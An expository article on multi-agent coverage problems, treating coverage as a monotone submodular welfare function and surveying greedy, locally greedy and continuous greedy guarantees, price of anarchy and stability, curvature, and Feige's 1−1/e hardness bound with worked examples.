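# Coverage as social welfare in multi-agent action selection: greedy, continuous and equilibrium guarantees

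## Agents whose actions cover a common set

In a multi-agent coverage problem, several agents each choose one action, and each action covers some elements of a common set. The value to the group is the total worth of the elements that at least one agent covers, so covering an element a second time adds nothing. Engineers face this problem when they place sensors or send out drones. Economists study it when rival firms choose locations, and biologists study it when animals spread over patches of food. The theory comes partly from combinatorial optimisation, the study of how to find good choices among very many, and partly from game theory, the study of agents who each pursue their own payoff.

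Trying every joint choice quickly becomes infeasible as the number of agents grows. With two actions each, 30 agents have about a billion joint choices and 60 agents have about a billion billion. The agents may also not know one another's options, or not care about the group. Most results in the field therefore prove that some simpler way of choosing always achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible value. Two fractions recur, 1/2 and 1−1/e (about 63%). Both depend on the fact that the more a group already covers, the less a further action can add.

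### The model

Let U be the universe, the set of elements that actions can cover, and give each element u a weight w(u) of zero or more. Agent i has a menu of actions, and each action is a subset of U. Every agent picks one action from its own menu. The social welfare of the joint choice (a₁, …, aₙ) is the weight of the union:

W(a₁, …, aₙ) = Σ w(u), summed over every u in a₁ ∪ a₂ ∪ … ∪ aₙ.

*Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) states the problem in this form and puts no condition on the menus of actions, which can differ from agent to agent. An action may cover one element or many. One motivating example is a fleet of drones watching the perimeter of a wildfire. Each drone decides where to look from its own view of the fire, with very little information about its neighbours.

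A small example shows most of what can go wrong. Elements x and y are worth 1 each, and z is worth 0. Agent A can cover either x or y, and agent B can cover either x or z. The best joint choice is for A to cover y and B to cover x, which gives a welfare of 2. If A covers x instead, the welfare is 1 whichever action B takes. A has no reason to prefer y based on its own options, since x and y are worth the same. A should leave x to B because B can cover nothing else of value, but A may not know this.

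### Diminishing returns, and a proof

To state the property exactly, we pool all the agents' actions into one ground set, counting "A covers x" and "B covers x" as separate actions. *The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) uses this convention. For any set S of actions, f(S) is the total weight of the elements covered by at least one action in S. A function defined this way from a weighted universe is called a coverage function. The rule that each agent takes only one action limits which sets S the group can choose, but it doesn't change f.

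The marginal gain of an action a, given the actions S already chosen, is f(S ∪ {a}) − f(S). A function f is monotone if adding actions never lowers its value. It is submodular if, whenever S is contained in T and a lies outside T,

f(S ∪ {a}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {a}) − f(T).

In words, an action adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it.

Coverage functions are monotone and submodular. Let C(S) be the union of the actions in S. Adding a to S newly covers the elements of a outside C(S), so the marginal gain is the weight of a \ C(S). Weights are nonnegative, so the gain is too, and f is monotone. If S is contained in T, then C(S) is contained in C(T), so a \ C(T) is contained in a \ C(S) and weighs no more. Adding a to T therefore gains no more than adding it to S, which makes f submodular. In the example, B's move to x gains 1 if A is on y and 0 if A is on x.

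Not every monotone submodular function is a coverage function. Suppose three couriers are available to carry two parcels, and each courier can carry only one. The value of sending a set S of couriers is min(|S|, 2). The first courier adds 1, the second adds 1 and the third adds nothing, so the function is monotone and submodular. But no weighted universe produces these values. Any two couriers together are worth 2, the sum of what each is worth alone, so no two of them could share an element of positive weight. All three together would then be worth 3, but their actual value is 2.

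Chakrabarty and Huang (2012), in *Testing Coverage Functions*, turned this kind of argument into a general test. They use the values of f to compute a W-coefficient for each non-empty set S of actions. If f is a coverage function, this coefficient is the total weight of the elements that lie in every action of S and in no other action (*The Complexity of Partial Function Extension for Coverage Functions*, 2019). A single negative coefficient therefore rules out coverage. Chakrabarty and Huang also proved the converse, that f is a coverage function if no coefficient is negative. For the set of all three couriers, the coefficient is the sum of the single values, minus the sum of the pair values, plus the value of the triple. This gives 3 − 6 + 2 = −1, so f is not a coverage function, because the elements common to all three couriers would need a total weight of −1.

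Four values are enough to show that a function isn't submodular, but showing that it isn't a coverage function can take exponentially many, as Chakrabarty and Huang proved by constructing examples. The central guarantees need only monotonicity and submodularity, so they apply to the couriers as well as to the drones.

These guarantees don't apply to teamwork in the strong sense. If two people must lift a beam together, the first to arrive adds 0 and the second adds 1, so returns increase. If both stay at home, neither can improve the outcome by turning up alone. The group can therefore be stuck at zero however valuable the beam is, so no guarantee of a constant fraction of the optimum holds.

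### What the elements stand for

In *A Submodularity-Based Approach for Multi-Agent Optimal Coverage Problems* (Sun, Cassandras and Meng, 2017), the universe is a region with obstacles, and an action is a sensor position from a finite list. A sensor detects an event at a visible point with a probability that falls with distance, and it detects nothing behind an obstacle. Sensors succeed or fail independently, so the chance that at least one detects an event at a given point is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is sensor i's detection probability there. Welfare is the sum of this chance over the region, with more weight on places where events are likelier. A new sensor k adds pₖ Π(1 − pᵢ) at each point, which is its own chance of detection times the chance that all the others miss. The product can only shrink as sensors join, so the objective is monotone submodular, and Sun and colleagues can apply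 the 1−1/e guarantee for greedy selection. The objective is also a coverage function. If we fix which positions would detect an event at each point, welfare is the total weight of the points that the chosen positions detect. Averaging over all such patterns, weighted by their probabilities, again gives the weight of a union.

Fujii lists competitive facility location as one application. The elements are customers, and an action opens a facility at one site. An element is either covered or not, so a customer whose value depends on which site serves her is represented by more than one element. If she is worth 5 to the group when a near site serves her and 3 when only a far one does, she becomes two elements, one of weight 3 that both sites cover and one of weight 2 that only the near site covers.

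In caching, one action can cover many elements. Goemans, Li, Mirrokni and colleagues (2006), in *Market sharing games applied to content distribution in ad hoc networks*, proposed that a mobile operator reward subscribers who seldom move for storing popular data items. Subscribers passing through could then fetch the items from them, saving scarce wireless spectrum. In coverage terms, each item is an element weighted by demand, and an action is a collection of items that fits into one subscriber's storage. A second copy of an item adds no coverage if the first can serve everyone nearby.

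Research projects have a similar structure, since two teams that solve the same problem produce only one solution. Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, mention funders who use grants to draw researchers towards particular topics, but their main example is animals that scatter over patches of food. Each player picks one site without knowing what the others pick, and the group collects the value of every site visited. Collet and Korman concede that this may be too strong an assumption for foraging, because it lets a single visitor consume a whole patch, and they suggest capping what one individual can eat. A patch then yields the smaller of what its visitors can eat and what it holds. This is the same function as in the couriers example, so it still has diminishing returns even though it is no longer pure coverage.

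### Equilibria and the ratios that measure them

The approximation ratio of a procedure is the fraction of the optimal welfare that it is guaranteed to reach on every instance. If a procedure lets A choose first, with ties broken arbitrarily, and then lets B choose, A may pick x, and the welfare is then 1 out of a possible 2. This instance alone shows that the procedure's ratio is at most 1/2.

Agents who choose for themselves need payoffs. Suppose each agent receives its marginal gain, the welfare that would vanish if it withdrew. A Nash equilibrium is a joint choice from which no agent gains by changing only its own action. The example has four joint choices:

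| A covers | B covers | Welfare | A's payoff | B's payoff | Profitable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | 1 | 0 | 0 | A moves to y |
| x | z | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| y | x | 2 | 1 | 1 | none |
| y | z | 1 | 1 | 0 | B moves to x |

Two of them are equilibria. When A is on x and B is on z, A gains nothing by moving to y, where it would also earn 1, and B would earn nothing by moving to x, because A already covers it. The group achieves only half the coverage it could, although no agent has made a mistake.

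The price of anarchy is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the optimal welfare, which is 1/2 in this example. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium, here 2/2 = 1. Fujii traces the two measures to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) and to Anshelevich and colleagues (2008). For a class of games, each price is the lowest value over all games in the class. With marginal-gain payoffs, the price of anarchy is never below 1/2, so this example is a worst case.

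Both numbers depend on the payoff rule as well as on the menus. If agents on the same element split its weight equally, B can earn 1/2 by joining A on x, so "A on x, B on z" is no longer an equilibrium. A then earns only 1/2 on x and does better by moving to y, which brings the pair to the optimum. This example doesn't show that equal sharing is better in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues give games in which even the best equilibrium under equal sharing reaches little more than half the optimum.

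All ratios here are at most 1, and higher is better. Many papers use the reciprocal. For example, Collet and Korman report a price of anarchy of at most 2 for equal sharing, which is a ratio of at least 1/2 here.

### Private information

So far A could in principle look up B's menu. Now suppose that the road to x is sometimes blocked for B. On an open day B may cover x or z, and on a blocked day only z. B knows which kind of day it is, and A doesn't. This private information is B's type. In Fujii's formulation an agent's type determines its menu, as when volunteers differ in when they are free or which tasks they can do. The formulation also handles types that change an action's value, because one can list the same action separately for each type.

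A common prior is a probability distribution over all agents' types that every agent knows in advance. For instance, the agents might all know that B's road is open with probability 1/2. The prior is independent if learning one agent's type gives no information about the others' types. A storm that could close both A's and B's roads would make their types correlated.

A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's action for each type it may have. B's sensible strategy is "x if the road is open, z if it is blocked". A has only one type, so its strategy is a single action. If A plays y, expected welfare is ½·2 + ½·1 = 1.5, and if A plays x, it is 1. Here y is best whatever B's type. Usually no single action is best against every type the other agents might have, and acting without knowing their types then reduces welfare.

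### Where 1−1/e comes from

Take n agents and n elements of equal weight, and let every agent be able to cover any one element. With assigned places they cover everything. Suppose instead that each agent picks an element uniformly at random, independently of the others. A given agent misses a given element with probability 1 − 1/n, and all n agents miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. The expected share of the universe that the group covers is therefore

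1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ.

For n = 2 this share is 0.75, because the two agents are equally likely to coincide, covering half the universe, or to spread out, covering all of it. The share falls to about 0.704 for three agents, 0.651 for ten and 0.634 for a hundred. It tends to 1 − 1/e, about 0.632, but stays above it, because (1 − 1/n)ⁿ rises towards 1/e without reaching it.

The loss arises entirely because the agents choose independently. If they drew a random one-to-one assignment together, each agent would still pick each element with probability 1/n, but the group would cover every element. Independent agents who all follow the same rule cannot reduce the loss by favouring some elements over others. If the rule picks element u with probability p(u), the expected number of missed elements is Σ(1 − p(u))ⁿ, which is smallest when all the probabilities are equal.

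The 1 − 1/e bound still holds when sites have unequal values, although the best common rule changes. Collet and Korman let k players choose uniformly among the k most valuable sites, and the same calculation shows that they collect on average more than 1 − 1/e of those sites' total value. That total is the most that k coordinated players could collect. Favouring the more valuable sites does slightly better. With two players and two sites worth 1 and 0.5, uniform choice collects 1.125 out of 1.5 on average, or 75%. The best common rule visits the richer site with probability 2/3 and collects about 1.167, or 78%. Collet and Korman measure the price of anarchy against this best common rule instead of the coordinated optimum, so a large group with a price of anarchy of 1 can still collect only about 63% of what coordinated players would.

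## Greedy selection and the limit on fast algorithms, 1977 to 1998

The 1−1/e guarantee for greedy choice goes back at least to 1977 and a problem in corporate finance. A company that paid its bills by cheque kept its money until each cheque cleared. The delay depended on the bank's city and the city where the client cashed the cheque. In *Location of Bank Accounts to Optimize Float*, Cornuejols, Fisher and Nemhauser (1977) asked where a company should open up to k accounts to keep its money longest. The company pays each client from whichever account clears most slowly, so a new account adds only the days by which it extends the longest existing delay for each client. This is facility location again, with clients as customers and days of delay as the value of service, and the objective is a coverage function.

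The company may pick any k accounts from a single list. This makes the problem simpler than one where each agent has its own menu, and greedy selection has a better guarantee for it.

### Choosing k actions from one list

The greedy algorithm starts with an empty set and, at each of k steps, adds the action with the largest marginal gain. Picking 20 actions from a list of 100 this way takes 1,810 evaluations of marginal gain, whereas an exhaustive search would have to compare about 5 × 10²⁰ sets.

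Let f be a monotone submodular function with f(∅) = 0, let O be the best set of k actions, and let S be the set chosen so far. The gap is f(O) − f(S). The proof shows that each greedy step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap.

1. Since f is monotone, f(O) ≤ f(S ∪ O). Adding all of O to S would therefore close the gap.
2. Add the actions of O to S one at a time. By submodularity, each adds no more than it would add to S alone. The gains of these k actions, each measured on top of S alone, therefore sum to at least the gap.
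3. At least one of the k actions has a gain of at least 1/k of the gap. The greedy algorithm picks the action with the largest gain on the list, so it does at least as well.
4. The gap starts at f(O), and each step multiplies it by at most 1 − 1/k. After k steps it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ f(O).

The greedy choice is therefore worth at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the optimum. That is 75% for k = 2, 70.4% for k = 3 and 65.1% for k = 10, and it stays above 1 − 1/e for every k. If k agents each pick one of k equal elements at random, they cover the same fraction on average. Each agent covers, on average, exactly 1/k of what the others have missed, and 1/k is also the smallest share of the remaining gap to the optimum that a greedy step can close.

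Cornuejols and colleagues proved the bound for the bank-account problem, stating it as a loss of at most ((k−1)/k)ᵏ. *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* (Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, 1978) extended it to all monotone submodular functions. Both papers gave examples in which greedy choice does no better than the bound.

One such example for k = 2 is a square of four cells, each worth 1. The list contains the top row, the bottom row and the left column. The two rows cover all four cells. But each action covers two cells at the start, so the greedy algorithm may take the column. Either row then adds only one new cell, and the total is 3 out of 4.

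For k = 3, take a cube of 27 cells. The list contains the three horizontal layers, which together cover the cube, and one vertical slice in each of the other two directions. Every action covers 9 cells, so the algorithm may begin with a vertical slice. The other vertical slice and each of the layers now add 6, and the algorithm may take the vertical slice. Each layer then adds 4. The total is 9 + 6 + 4 = 19 out of 27, which is exactly 1 − (2/3)³. The same construction works for any k, with a k-dimensional cube. Adding a tiny extra element to each vertical slice forces the algorithm to choose it, so the construction doesn't depend on how the algorithm breaks ties.

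Greedy selection still has a guarantee when each step finds only an approximately best action. This matters because the action with the largest gain is sometimes hard to find. In the caching example, choosing the best collection of items for one subscriber's storage is a difficult packing problem. *Revisiting the Greedy Approach to Submodular Set Function Maximization* (Goundan and Schulz, 2007) analyzes the case where each step finds an action with at least a fraction β of the largest gain. Each step then closes β/k of the gap instead of 1/k, and the ratio becomes 1 − e^(−β), which is about 39% for β = 1/2.

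A similar formula covers functions that are not quite submodular. Their submodularity ratio γ is the largest number, up to 1, for which the separate gains of any group of actions sum to at least γ times their joint gain. Das and Kempe proved that greedy choice from one list guarantees a ratio of 1 − e^(−γ), according to *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* (2026). For the two people who must lift a beam together, the separate gains are zero and the joint gain is 1, so γ and the guaranteed ratio are both 0.

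More computation improves the guaranteed ratio, but slowly. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied algorithms that start from every set of q actions and complete each one greedily. For k = 10, the guarantee rises from 65.1% to 68.8% with q = 1 and to 72.5% with q = 2, while each increase in q multiplies the work by roughly the length of the list. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee more with the same order of work. This limit applies to arbitrary monotone submodular functions, which an algorithm can examine only by querying their values. In a coverage problem the algorithm can read the sets themselves, and whether a better method could exploit this remained open for another twenty years.

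### When each agent has its own menu

When each agent has its own menu of actions, the agents can choose one after another in a fixed order, each taking the action with the largest marginal gain given the earlier choices. Goundan and Schulz credit this "locally greedy" method, and the proof that it guarantees at least half the optimal value, to Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978).

Write aᵢ for the action that agent i takes, Sᵢ for the actions of the first i agents, S for the full greedy choice and oᵢ for agent i's action in the optimal choice O. Then

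f(O) ≤ f(S ∪ O)
≤ f(S) + Σ [f(S ∪ {oᵢ}) − f(S)]
≤ f(S) + Σ [f(Sᵢ₋₁ ∪ {oᵢ}) − f(Sᵢ₋₁)]
≤ f(S) + Σ [f(Sᵢ) − f(Sᵢ₋₁)]
= 2f(S).

The first two lines repeat steps 1 and 2 of the earlier proof. The third holds because Sᵢ₋₁ is contained in S, so oᵢ would have added at least as much when agent i chose as it would at the end. The fourth holds because agent i could have taken oᵢ then and took something at least as good. The greedy gains in the last sum add up to f(S), which gives the factor of 2.

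The proof holds for any order of the agents. Each agent needs to know what the earlier agents chose, but not what actions will be available to later ones. (Later work on teams of machines studies agents who see only some of the earlier choices.) Goundan and Schulz noted in 2007 that this result seemed relatively unknown, and showed that several newer algorithms, including one for wireless sensors, were the same method.

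The running example shows that 1/2 is exact, since A may go first and take x, which leaves B nothing to add. The ratio stays close to 1/2 even without the tie between x and y. If x is worth 1.01, A strictly prefers it, and the pair gets 1.01 out of a possible 2.01.

Goundan and Schulz used an example of the same form to show that taking the most valuable action on any menu first, instead of following a fixed order, doesn't help. At the start, "A covers x", "A covers y" and "B covers x" are all worth 1, so the algorithm may still begin by sending A to x.

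The example also shows where the 1−1/e argument fails. With a single list, every action in the optimal set remains available until the algorithm takes it, so some action can always close at least 1/k of the gap. With separate menus, an agent can't choose again. Once A has chosen x, the gap is 1, and only A covering y would close it. The single-list proof needs B to close at least half of the gap, but B can't close any of it. The loss comes from greedy choice rather than the problem itself, since the continuous method, developed three decades later, recovers 1−1/e for separate menus.

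Greedy selection, which takes the best allowed action at each step, keeps its guarantee of 1/2 whenever the allowed sets form a matroid. This means that every subset of an allowed set is allowed, and that a smaller allowed set can always gain some action from a larger one and remain allowed. "At most k actions" and "at most one action from each menu" both define matroids. If the choice must satisfy M matroids at once, the guarantee is 1/(M+1), which Goundan and Schulz again credit to Fisher and colleagues. For example, if each site also has room for only one agent, there are two matroids and the guarantee falls to 1/3.

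### Curvature

The worst cases above rely on actions that become worthless once others are in place. In the running example, A adds nothing on x if B is there. If every action keeps part of its value whatever the others do, greedy choice does better, and curvature measures by how much. Let X be the pooled list of all actions. The curvature of f is

c = 1 − min [f(X) − f(X \ {a})] / f({a}),

where the minimum runs over all actions a that have some value alone. The fraction is the share of its stand-alone value that an action still adds when the group has already taken every other action on the list. If c = 0, actions never overlap and their values simply add up. If c = 1, at least one action can become worthless.

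Conforti and Cornuéjols introduced the measure in 1984 and proved that greedy choice over a matroid secures 1/(1+c), as Goundan and Schulz report. For separate menus, the result follows from a small change to the proof of 1/2. That proof began by replacing f(S ∪ O) with the smaller number f(O), which throws away whatever the greedy actions would add on top of the optimal ones. Let G be the sum of the greedy gains of those agents whose greedy action differs from their optimal one. Each of these actions would add at least 1 − c of its stand-alone value on top of O and the other greedy actions, and its greedy gain was no larger than its stand-alone value. Therefore

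f(O) + (1 − c)G ≤ f(S ∪ O) ≤ f(S) + G.

Rearranging gives f(O) ≤ f(S) + cG. Since G is at most f(S), the optimum is at most (1 + c) f(S).

Suppose that sensors A and B in the running example each detect an event at their position with probability 1/2, independently of each other. One sensor on x is worth 1/2, and a second adds 1/4. An action therefore keeps at least half of its value whatever the other sensor does, so c = 1/2 and the guarantee is 2/3. If A goes first and picks x, B also picks x, because it still adds 1/4 there. The expected welfare is then 3/4, compared with an optimum of 1 when A watches y and B watches x. The actual ratio of 3/4 is a little above the guaranteed 2/3. As the sensors become more reliable, c rises towards 1 and both ratios fall towards 1/2.

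For choosing k actions from a single list, the refined ratio is at least (1 − e^(−c))/c. This is about 79% for c = 1/2 and falls to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for c = 1.

Curvature has a practical weakness, because it is calculated by comparing each action with the entire list, including combinations that the group could never choose. If the list has ten positions from which a half-reliable sensor can watch only the same spot, the tenth sensor keeps only 1/512 of its value. Curvature is then 0.998, even if the group has only two sensors to place. Welikala and Cassandras (2024), in *Performance-Guaranteed Solutions for Multi-Agent Optimal Coverage Problems*, compared five alternative measures proposed by other researchers on the problem of placing agents among obstacles. Such measures can guarantee more than 1−1/e for a particular map, but how much more depends on the agents' sensing abilities,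 and the measures often require a lot of computation.

### Feige's limit

Greedy choice from one list can achieve as little as 1−1/e of the optimal value, but this doesn't rule out a better algorithm, since a person can easily solve the cube example on which greedy does badly. In *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (1998), Feige proved that, under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm has a better guarantee than 1−1/e.

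An algorithm is "fast" here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible. Maximum coverage is the problem of choosing k sets from a list so that their union contains as many elements as possible. Feige showed that for any ε > 0, guaranteeing a ratio of 1 − 1/e + ε for this problem is NP-hard. Earlier work had shown that some ratio below 1 was NP-hard to guarantee, but had not found the threshold.

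Feige's construction uses the same cubes as the greedy example, in more dimensions. If a cube is h cells long in each of many directions, the h parallel slices in any one direction cover it completely. But h slices in h different directions overlap as much as independent random sets of that size would, and cover exactly 1 − (1 − 1/h)ʰ of the cells. For large h this is close to 63%.

Picking parallel slices is easy with a single cube. Feige's instances contain many cubes, and each available set consists of one slice from each of a large number of them. Choosing a set for its slice of one cube therefore also fixes a slice in each of its other cubes. Whether the slices can be parallel in every cube at once depends on a logical formula that Feige builds into the instance.

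The formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". A theorem from the early 1990s shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that some assignment of true and false fully satisfies from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed share of the clauses. In Feige's instance, each direction of a cube represents one assignment of values to a few of the formula's variables, and each set represents a partial answer about the formula.

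If some assignment satisfies every clause, the sets that encode it are consistent, so their slices are parallel in every cube and together cover every element without overlapping. If every assignment violates a fixed share of the clauses, the partial answers conflict almost everywhere, so the slices point in different directions in nearly every cube. The same number of sets then covers at most slightly more than 1 − 1/e of the elements.

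Feige had to exclude two ways of beating this. The first is to allocate more sets to some cubes than to others, which covers less on average than an even allocation because coverage within a cube has diminishing returns. The second is to choose sets that give many cubes at least two parallel slices. Feige showed that such a choice would yield answers about the formula that agree more often than its violated clauses allow.

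Suppose a fast algorithm for maximum coverage guaranteed at least 64% of the best possible coverage. On an instance built from a satisfiable formula, it would cover at least 64% of the elements. On an instance built from the other kind of formula, with h large enough, no choice of sets covers that much. The algorithm would therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula, and every problem in NP would have a fast solution. The argument also applies to an algorithm that only estimates the best possible coverage, without finding the sets that achieve it.

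The limit also applies when each agent has a menu, because each of k agents could have the whole list as its menu. If two agents pick the same set, the second adds nothing, so the problem is the same as choosing k sets from the list. The limit is lower when actions can also reduce the value. *Stronger Hardness for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2026) gives a limit of 8/17, or about 47%, for non-negative submodular functions that need not be monotone.

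### Ordinary instances and small groups

Feige's theorem concerns guarantees that hold on every instance and does not establish how often hard instances occur. The hard instances he built encode logical formulas in high-dimensional cubes, and a map of sensor positions may have nothing like this structure. Greedy choice may come very close to the optimum on such a map, and low curvature can sometimes be used to prove that it does. Laitila and Moilanen (2015), in *New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions*, derived guarantees that depend on the overlap between the greedy choice and the best one. Two choices that each take more than half of the list must share some actions, and if k equals the length of the list, greedy choice is trivially optimal.

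The theorem also does not rule out better guarantees for small groups. For a fixed k, one can try every set of k actions in a time that grows as the kth power of the length of the list. With two agents and a thousand actions, a computer can check all of the roughly half a million pairs. This left open whether some method faster than brute force could beat 1−1/e, with a running time that grows steeply with k but slowly with the length of the list.

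In 2019 two papers gave a negative answer, under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that solving the kind of formula described above takes time exponential in the number of variables. Gap-ETH makes the same claim for the easier task of telling satisfiable formulas from those that are far from satisfiable. Assuming Gap-ETH, Cohen-Addad, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Tight FPT Approximations for k-Median and k-Means*, used Feige's construction to show that the exponent in the running time must grow with k. Manurangsi (2019), in *Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage*, proved that it must grow in proportion to k, as it does for brute force, even when some k sets are known to cover everything. *A Survey on Approximation in Parameterized Complexity* (2020) concluded that there was essentially no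 trade-off between brute force and greedy choice. *Almost Optimal Time Lower Bound for Approximating Parameterized Clique, CSP, and More* (2024) derived a slightly weaker bound from ETH alone.

A computer-checked proof has since refuted both assumptions. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published an algorithm, found by its model, that solves such formulas in less than exponential time, which contradicts ETH. It also contradicts Gap-ETH, because an algorithm that solves formulas can tell the two kinds apart. OpenAI released the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, for a weaker bound that is still below exponential. The lower bounds for small groups therefore rest on a false premise, and it is again unknown whether an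 intermediate method exists. The new algorithm doesn't provide a practical one, since Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Feige's own theorem is unaffected because it assumes only that P ≠ NP, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential but still much slower than polynomial. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1−1/e for maximum coverage.

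## The continuous method and the welfare problem, from 2001

For agents with separate menus, greedy choice guarantees 1/2, and by Feige's theorem no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 1−1/e. For general monotone submodular welfare, the best possible guarantee could have been anywhere between the two. Research on auctions closed this gap.

### Dividing items among bidders

An auctioneer has m items to hand out, and each item can go to only one bidder. Bidder i has a valuation vᵢ, where vᵢ(S) is the value to that bidder of a bundle S of items. The welfare problem is to divide the items so that the sum of the bidders' values is as large as possible. In this version the bidders report their values truthfully, so the difficulty is purely computational.

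If the valuations are monotone submodular, the welfare problem is the problem of choosing one action per menu, with the items as the agents and the bidders as each item's menu. Let the ground set contain every pair "item j goes to bidder i", and let f(S) be the total value that the bidders get from the pairs in S. Adding a pair gives one bidder another item, which never lowers that bidder's value and adds no more to a large bundle than to a smaller one inside it, so f is monotone submodular. If every valuation is a coverage function, f is also a coverage function, on a universe that contains a separate copy of the elements for each bidder.

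Suppose a clinic has a van and a bicycle for two nurses, each of whom needs one vehicle. Either nurse can use the van, but only the nurse in town can use the bicycle. This is the running example, with the van as agent A, the bicycle as agent B, and "the town nurse has a vehicle" as element x. If the clinic gives the van to the town nurse, the bicycle adds nothing, because the other nurse can't use it.

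Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan studied the welfare problem in *Combinatorial auctions with decreasing marginal utilities* (2001). Their algorithm goes through the items in any order and gives each one to the bidder whose value rises most. They proved that it achieves at least half of the optimal welfare. The algorithm is the locally greedy method applied to auctions, so the 1978 proof already covered it.

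### Raising probabilities gradually

Greedy choice fails in the clinic example because it assigns the whole van to one nurse before considering the bicycle. In 2008 Vondrák published continuous greedy, a method that avoids such early commitments. It raises the probabilities of all agents' actions together in small steps and draws actual choices only at the end. In 2011 Calinescu, Chekuri, Pál and Vondrák presented the method for all matroids and proved that it guarantees 1−1/e of the optimum.

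Give each action a a probability yₐ, and let R be the random set that includes each action independently with its own probability. The multilinear extension of f is the expected value of R:

F(y) = E[f(R)] = Σ f(S) · Π yₐ · Π (1 − y_b),

where the sum runs over all sets S of actions, the first product over the actions a in S, and the second over the actions b outside S. If every probability is 0 or 1, F agrees with f. A list of 30 actions already gives about a billion terms, but for a coverage function the sum collapses to one term per element:

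F(y) = Σ w(u) · [1 − Π (1 − yₐ)],

where the product runs over the actions that cover u. This is the formula for sensors that detect events independently, with the probability of choosing an action in place of the probability of detection. In the running example, let p and r be the probabilities that A covers x and y, and q the probability that B covers x. Then F = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) + r.

The algorithm starts at time 0 with every probability at 0 and stops at time 1. At each moment it computes the expected marginal gain of every action,

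ωₐ = E[f(R ∪ {a}) − f(R)].

For each agent, the method then takes the action with the largest ωₐ on that agent's menu and raises its probability at rate 1, leaving the agent's other probabilities unchanged. At time 1, each agent's probabilities sum to 1.

Let O be the optimal joint choice and OPT its welfare. The proof that F reaches (1 − 1/e) OPT resembles the one for greedy choice from a single list.

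1. As in that proof, the gains that the actions of O would each add to a fixed R sum to at least f(O) − f(R). Averaging over R gives OPT ≤ F(y) + Σ ωₒ, where the sum runs over the actions o in O.
2. O contains one action from each menu, and the algorithm is raising an action from that menu with an expected gain at least as large. The expected gains of the rising actions therefore sum to at least OPT − F(y).
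3. If the probability of action a rises at rate 1, F rises at rate E[f(R ∪ {a}) − f(R \ {a})], the difference between having a for certain and certainly not having it. This is at least ωₐ, because R \ {a} is worth no more than R. The contributions of the different agents add up, so

dF/dt ≥ OPT − F.

4. The gap OPT − F therefore shrinks at a rate at least equal to its own size. It starts at OPT, so at time t it is at most e^(−t) OPT. At time 1, F is at least (1 − 1/e) OPT.

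With separate menus, step 2 failed for ordinary greedy choice because an agent that had chosen could not choose again. Under continuous greedy, every agent keeps adding probability until the end, so it can always move toward its action in the optimal choice.

Continuous greedy can end at exactly this ratio. Suppose that k agents can each cover any one of k equal elements. All of them may break the initial tie in favour of the same element. The other elements then have larger expected gains, so all the agents may turn to one of those next, and so on in rotation. Each agent ends with probability 1/k on every element, and the group covers 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the universe on average, as if every agent had chosen uniformly at random. Locally greedy choice covers everything in this example, so continuous greedy can do worse on some instances despite its better guarantee.

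### Steps and samples

A computer has to run the continuous method in steps of some size δ. In each step, every agent adds δ to the probability of its currently best action. Agents don't see each other's additions within a step, so several may add probability to the same element, which slightly reduces welfare. The bound on this loss counts only the cases in which a single agent's addition takes effect. With n agents, each has a chance of at least δ(1 − nδ) of being that agent, so each step closes at least this fraction of the gap to the optimal welfare. After 1/δ steps, the ratio to the optimum is at least 1 − e^(−(1−nδ)). For a hundred agents and steps of 1/10,000, the guarantee is 62.8%, compared with 63.2% for the continuous method.

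In the running example, ten steps are enough to recover most of the welfare lost to a bad first choice. At the start, x and y each have an expected gain of 1 for A. Suppose A makes the bad choice and puts 0.1 on x. B also puts 0.1 on x, since z is worthless. In the second step, B already covers x with probability 0.1, which lowers the expected gain of x for A to at most 0.9, while y is still worth 1. A therefore puts its second tenth on y, and the other eight as well for the same reason. B keeps adding to x. At the end, A covers x with probability 0.1 and y with probability 0.9, and B covers x for certain. The expected welfare is 1.9 out of 2, whereas ordinary greedy choice gets 1 if A breaks the tie the same way. With steps of size δ, the bad first move lowers expected welfare by only δ.

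For a general submodular function, the algorithm can't compute the expected gains exactly because F has too many terms. It estimates each ωₐ by drawing many random sets R and averaging the gain of a over them. Pokhriyal, Jain and Aggarwal (2026), in *Multi-Agent Combinatorial-Multi-Armed-Bandit framework*, give the standard worst-case number of evaluations for M bidders and N items. With steps of 1/(MN)² and (MN)⁵ samples for each pair of bidder and item at each step, the total is (MN)⁸, or about 656 billion for three bidders and ten items. A coverage function needs no sampling because its closed form gives every expected gain directly.

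### One draw per agent

At time 1, each agent uses the final probabilities to draw exactly one action from its own menu, independently of the other agents. Including each action independently could leave an agent with two actions or none. With one draw per agent, the expected welfare is at least F(y).

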